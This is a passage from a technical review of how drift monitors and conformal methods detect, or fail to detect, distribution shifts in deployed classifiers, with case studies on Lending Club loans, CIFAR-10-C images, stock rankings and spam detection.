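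Separate thresholds did not help consistently. For sketches and photographs, they improved the worst class, but the average over the worst tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%, and the prediction sets became almost three times as large. For the new sensor, they made almost no difference. Han and colleagues say that no statistic calculated from the source thresholds alone could have predicted which outcome would occur.

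These experiments show that class-conditional distributions can change so much that a guarantee fails badly for some classes while average coverage stays high. They do not measure the effect of invisible shifts, because replacing clip art with photographs changes the images in ways that a consistency test might well detect.

### The same method under pure label shift

Han and colleagues ran a further simulation in which only the class priors changed, using 10 or 60 classes, two kinds of score and ten repetitions. With separate source thresholds, average coverage was between 90.0% and 90.2%, and coverage for the worst class was between 88.7% and 89.2%. This result is expected in theory, because the simulation kept the distribution of scores within each class the same.

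For comparison, they calculated thresholds after reweighting the source cases to match the target inputs, a correction designed for covariate shift. Coverage of the worst class was then only 79.9% to 86.5%. The correction used more information about the target than the uncorrected thresholds did, but it reduced coverage because the covariate shift assumption was wrong.

Without label shift or a similar assumption, the operator needs target labels to estimate the thresholds. Han and colleagues prove that, if every class receives the same number of labels, estimating the thresholds of K classes to within ε at a fixed confidence level takes on the order of (log K) / ε² labels per class.

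Their procedure chooses each threshold from labeled target scores and guarantees, with 95% confidence, 90% coverage for all classes at once. With 60 classes, it needs 74 labeled examples per class before it can exclude any class from a prediction set. In the experiment with new people, its sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary target thresholds with 79 labeled examples per class, and 2.3 times as large with 149. The ordinary thresholds lack the joint guarantee. For a test with two classes, the same formula gives a minimum of 42 labeled examples per class. At a prevalence of 18%, a hospital would have to examine about 233 randomly chosen patients to find 42 with the disease.

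## Drift monitors tried on changes that leave the inputs alone

A bank may wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower will repay, so it cannot check a credit model's recent decisions against their outcomes. Many operators instead use a drift monitor, software that compares recent inputs and predictions with those from a reference period and raises an alarm when they differ. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tried such a monitor on real loans after reversing some recorded outcomes and leaving the inputs unchanged.

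### Reversed outcomes in 1.37 million loans

The loans came from Lending Club, an American online lender, and covered 2008 to 2018. Solozobov trained a logistic regression on the 2008 loans to predict default, then monitored it without retraining in each of the next ten years. The monitor used four metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Alarm above |
|---|---|---|
| Score PSI | Change in the distribution of predicted risk | 0.25 |
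| Feature PSI | Change in the distributions of the inputs | 0.25 |
| Entropy | Uncertainty of the predictions | 0.5 |
| Confidence gap | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between old and new confidence levels | 0.15 |

PSI stands for population stability index, a standard measure in banking. It divides the possible values into ranges and adds up

PSI = Σ_i (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i),

where p_i and q_i are the shares of source and target cases in range i. It is zero if the shares have not changed, and a common rule treats anything above 0.2 as drift.

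Solozobov reversed the outcomes of 3% of the loans from 2009, swapping defaults and repayments, and raised the share in steps to 25% from 2013 onwards. In all ten years, every metric had exactly the same value as with the true outcomes. In another comparison, Solozobov added random noise to three of the inputs, with and without reversed outcomes. The noise changed the metrics, but reversing outcomes as well made no further difference. Solozobov reports the same pattern in a companion study of fraud in 590,540 online transactions.

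The reversals were large enough to ruin a credit model. In 2015, 20% of borrowers defaulted. If Solozobov chose the loans at random, reversing the outcomes of a quarter of them raises the recorded default rate to 35% (0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80%). About 57% of the recorded defaulters then have applications that look like those of borrowers who repaid.

The monitor calculates all four metrics from the inputs and the model's predictions. Reversing an outcome changes neither, so the monitored data are identical before and after, whereas the earlier proof about power needed only two data sets with the same distribution. The metrics would have stayed the same even if Solozobov had reversed every outcome. He acknowledges this and calls the result a structural verification, meaning a check that no outcomes had leaked into the monitoring code. The experiment is therefore evidence about the software,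 not about how often the relation between applications and defaults changes in real lending.

PSI can also miss an ordinary label shift. In the example of the blood test with three readings, if prevalence rises from 18% to 50%, the PSI of the readings is 0.18, which is below both thresholds. A larger sample would not help, because the thresholds are fixed.

### A monitor that was already raising alarms

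The results for the unaltered loans are more informative because the inputs had changed so much on their own. Feature PSI was 0.51 in 2009 and stayed above that level, and from 2012 all four metrics exceeded their thresholds. An operator would have had good reason to review the model. But the alarms were the same whether or not a quarter of the outcomes were wrong, so the operator could not have learned from them which problem to look for.

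By then the alarms were also of little use for detecting visible changes. Solozobov combined the four metrics into a single severity score, and adding noise to the inputs altered that score in only one of the ten years. In 2013 the noise even lowered entropy, from 0.765 to 0.736, and the confidence gap, from 0.406 to 0.380. Solozobov points out that keeping a 2008 model for a decade is a stress test, and that a bank would normally retrain it.

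### Relabeled photographs and stock rankings

Sanderink tested one monitoring rule on visible and invisible changes. The rule predicts how wrong a model is likely to be on each item and pools these predictions into a warning score. She applied it to batches of 10,000 images from CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small photographs with artificial corruptions. She measured its success by AUROC, the probability that a bad case receives a higher warning score than a good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

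The AUROC was 0.955 when corruption had altered the images and exactly 0.500 when only the labels had changed. As with the loans, the 0.500 was guaranteed, because identical images make every comparison a tie and a tie counts as half. The 0.955 is still useful because it rules out the explanation that the rule was too weak to detect anything.

Sanderink also applied the rule to a model that ranks up to 100 American stocks by expected return. The rule's AUROC for detecting days on which the model ranked the stocks badly was about 0.55. This result supports her theorem less strongly than the photographs do, because nobody can hold the inputs fixed in a stock market. With so few stocks, whose prices tend to move together, a pooled score is noisy and may fail even when the inputs do change. Sanderink treats this as a separate cause of failure.

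Monitoring the realised returns worked better. An index of how well the model's past rankings had matched the actual ones recognised bad days with an AUROC of 0.72 over the full period and 0.75 over the final 14 months. However, the trading rule that paused when the index was low had a lower risk-adjusted return than one that never paused.

### Benchmarks that leave out invisible shifts

General-purpose drift detectors have the same limitation. In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) analysed ten detectors that need no labels and tested seven of them on eleven real-world data streams. They argue that such detectors cannot find a change in q(y|x) unless the inputs change too.

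Lukats and colleagues did not test the limit, although Solozobov cites their benchmark as experimental confirmation of it. They found that the synthetic data streams in two standard software packages often change only the rule that assigns the labels. They judged those streams unsuitable and built two new ones in which the inputs change too. In one of the new streams, five of the seven detectors, at their best settings, detected all 30 changes.

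Leaving out undetectable changes is reasonable when ranking detectors, since all of them would fail equally. But the published detection rates then apply only to changes that affect the inputs. A detector that missed nothing in 30 attempts could still miss a new reference standard.

Even changes that affect the inputs can be hard to detect in real data. One data stream consists of wing-beat recordings from insects in a trap. The trap's temperature changed abruptly five times, which altered how fast the insects beat their wings. The detector with the best combined score for speed, false alarms and missed changes missed 60% of the changes. Another missed none, but took about 150 readings on average to detect a change and raised a false alarm roughly once every 4,900 readings.

 

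### Conformal blindness

The proof about unlabeled inputs does not apply to a monitor that receives the true labels, but such a monitor can still miss very large changes. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs such changes for a detector called a conformal test martingale.

1. Choose a score A(x, y) for how typical a labeled case is, such as the model's probability for the true label.
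2. When a new labeled case arrives, rank its score among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random. The rank, as a share of the number of cases, is the case's p-value.
3. If the cases would be equally probable in any order, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
4. Start with a stake of 1 and bet at fair odds that the p-values are not evenly spread. A large total is evidence that the distribution has changed.

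The detector misses a change if the p-values stay uniformly distributed after it, which happens if the scores have the same distribution before and after. Hallberg Szabadváry calls such a change an A-cryptic change-point, because whether the detector misses it depends on the score A.

In his example, x and y follow normal distributions with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 1/2. The best prediction of y is then x/2, and the score depends only on how far y is from that prediction. After 10,000 cases, the mean of x jumps to 20 and the mean of y to 10. The difference y − x/2 still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 3/4, so the scores have the same distribution as before and the detector does not react. When both means move to 2 instead, the average difference becomes 1, and the detector's total rises above 10²⁵⁵.

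Solozobov describes these change-points as cases where the inputs keep their distribution while their relation to the outcome changes. But in the example, the relation between x and y stays the same and the inputs move by 20 standard deviations. This is an extreme covariate shift, obvious from x alone. It also does no harm, since the forecaster's prediction intervals remain valid and get no wider.

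With labels, the same kind of detector would catch the invisible shift in the original screening example. Let the score be the probability that the source data give to the patient's true diagnosis:

| Result and diagnosis | Score | Source, per 1,000 | Target, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, healthy | 97.7% | 779 | 665 |
| Positive, diseased | 79.8% | 162 | 168 |
| Positive, healthy | 20.2% | 41 | 35 |
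| Negative, diseased | 2.3% | 18 | 132 |

The lowest score becomes seven times as common, so low p-values accumulate and the bets win. Because the four scores differ, any change in these counts also changes the distribution of scores.

A drift detector whose score ignores the labels can miss a complete loss of accuracy. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), Hallberg Szabadváry used as the score the confidence of a classifier that recognised handwritten digits with 92.6% accuracy. He replaced each digit with a handwritten letter that received almost the same confidence. The detector did not react, although the classifier could no longer give a right answer. Average thresholded confidence, computed from the same scores, would still have estimated accuracy at about 92.6%. Comparing the images could have revealed the change.

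### Counting cases near the decision boundary

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, take a more optimistic view. They claim that their method can track changes in q(y|x) "vicariously", without labels, by counting the cases about which a classifier is uncertain. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x + b, these are the cases in the margin, where |w·x + b| ≤ 1. The margin density is their share of all cases:

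margin density = Σ q(x), summed over inputs with |w·x + b| ≤ 1.

The method raises an alarm when this share departs from its usual value by more than a set number of standard deviations. It then requests labels for a batch of new cases and retrains the classifier if accuracy has dropped.

The method relies on a classifier that spreads its weight over many informative features. If only some of the features change, the changed and unchanged features begin to point to different classes, and more cases fall into the margin. For example, a spam message might imitate the wording of ordinary mail but still contain suspicious links. When Sethi and Kantardzic used a classifier that relied on few features, the method raised no alarm on a set of phishing websites where accuracy was known to decline.

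The method was tested on six data sets in which the values of the most informative features were swapped within one class, halfway through the data. The swap reduced accuracy on one data set from 83.2% to 56.2%. The method detected all six changes with one false alarm, and raised no alarms when uninformative features were swapped instead. On four streams of spam, phishing and network-attack data, its accuracy was on average 1.3 percentage points lower than that of a monitor that used every label. The method requested labels for only 5% to 19% of the cases.

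This is good evidence that the method saves labels, but it does not show that the method can detect a change in q(y|x) alone, because swapping feature values changes the inputs. Margin density depends only on q(x) and the fixed classifier, so an invisible shift that keeps q(x) the same does not change it.

Changes in the inputs are not always enough either. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated several with two features, and compared margin density with the Hellinger distance, which measures the overall change in the inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for a linear classifier:

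| Change in the inputs | Rise in error rate | Change in margin density | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature shifts across the boundary | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Cases move away from the margin | 0 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Cases move towards the margin | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| All features shift, away from the margin | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.69 |

The middle rows show the method's advantage over the Hellinger distance, which does not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. In the last row, the error rate rises by 50 percentage points, but the margin density hardly changes. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such drastic changes rare in practice and leave them to other detectors.

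The method suits problems like spam, where an attacker has to alter the message to get past the filter. It would not help if people began to report newsletters they used to accept, because the messages would be the same.

Solozobov cites the method in support of another proposal, monitoring disagreement between several models when an attacker keeps the input distribution unchanged. But if the models are fixed, their rate of disagreement stays the same too, because whether they disagree depends only on the input. Solozobov notes that the proposal still needs testing at scale.

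### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these studies measures how often invisible shifts occur in deployed systems. Solozobov and Sanderink created the label changes themselves, and Lukats and colleagues write that for many real data streams it is unclear what kind of changes occur and when.

In the unaltered Lending Club data, the default rate rose from 16% in 2013 to 27% in 2017, yet all four metrics were lower in 2017. An operator who relied on them might have thought that conditions had improved slightly. However, PSI measures the size of a change, not its direction, so the applicants may have become riskier in ways that the model recognised. The default rate for the later years may also be too high if the data leave out loans that were still being repaid. Comparing predicted with actual defaults for each year would help show whether the model recognised the added risk, but Solozobov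 does not report that comparison.

Sanderink's stock model also failed without an obvious warning from market volatility. The average correlation between its rankings and the actual ones fell to about −0.07 in 2021 and to zero in 2024. Volatility is only one summary of the market, so the model's inputs may still have changed. The results come from a simulation on historical prices, not live trading.

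Solozobov cites a 2022 study by Eck and colleagues that found the opposite problem in deployed supply-chain models. Every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test they ran detected a highly significant change, but none mattered in practice. In medicine, the Manaus survey documents a large loss of sensitivity that a month's positive rate could not reveal, but one case is not enough to estimate how often such losses occur.

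Measuring how often this happens would require labeled target cases from many deployments, including those where nobody suspected a problem. For each deployment, researchers would run a consistency test on the inputs and use the labels to check whether the class-conditional distributions had changed. The estimate would be the share of deployments that passed the test despite a change, although this would include shifts that were visible in the inputs but missed by the test.

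Each hospital would need few diagnoses to detect a shift as large as the one in the screening example. Suppose researchers find 12 patients with the disease and count how many the test had detected. The count will be eight or lower 2.6% of the time if the sensitivity is still 90%, and 85% of the time if it has fallen to 56%. At a prevalence of 30%, finding 12 patients with the disease means examining about 40 people chosen at random.
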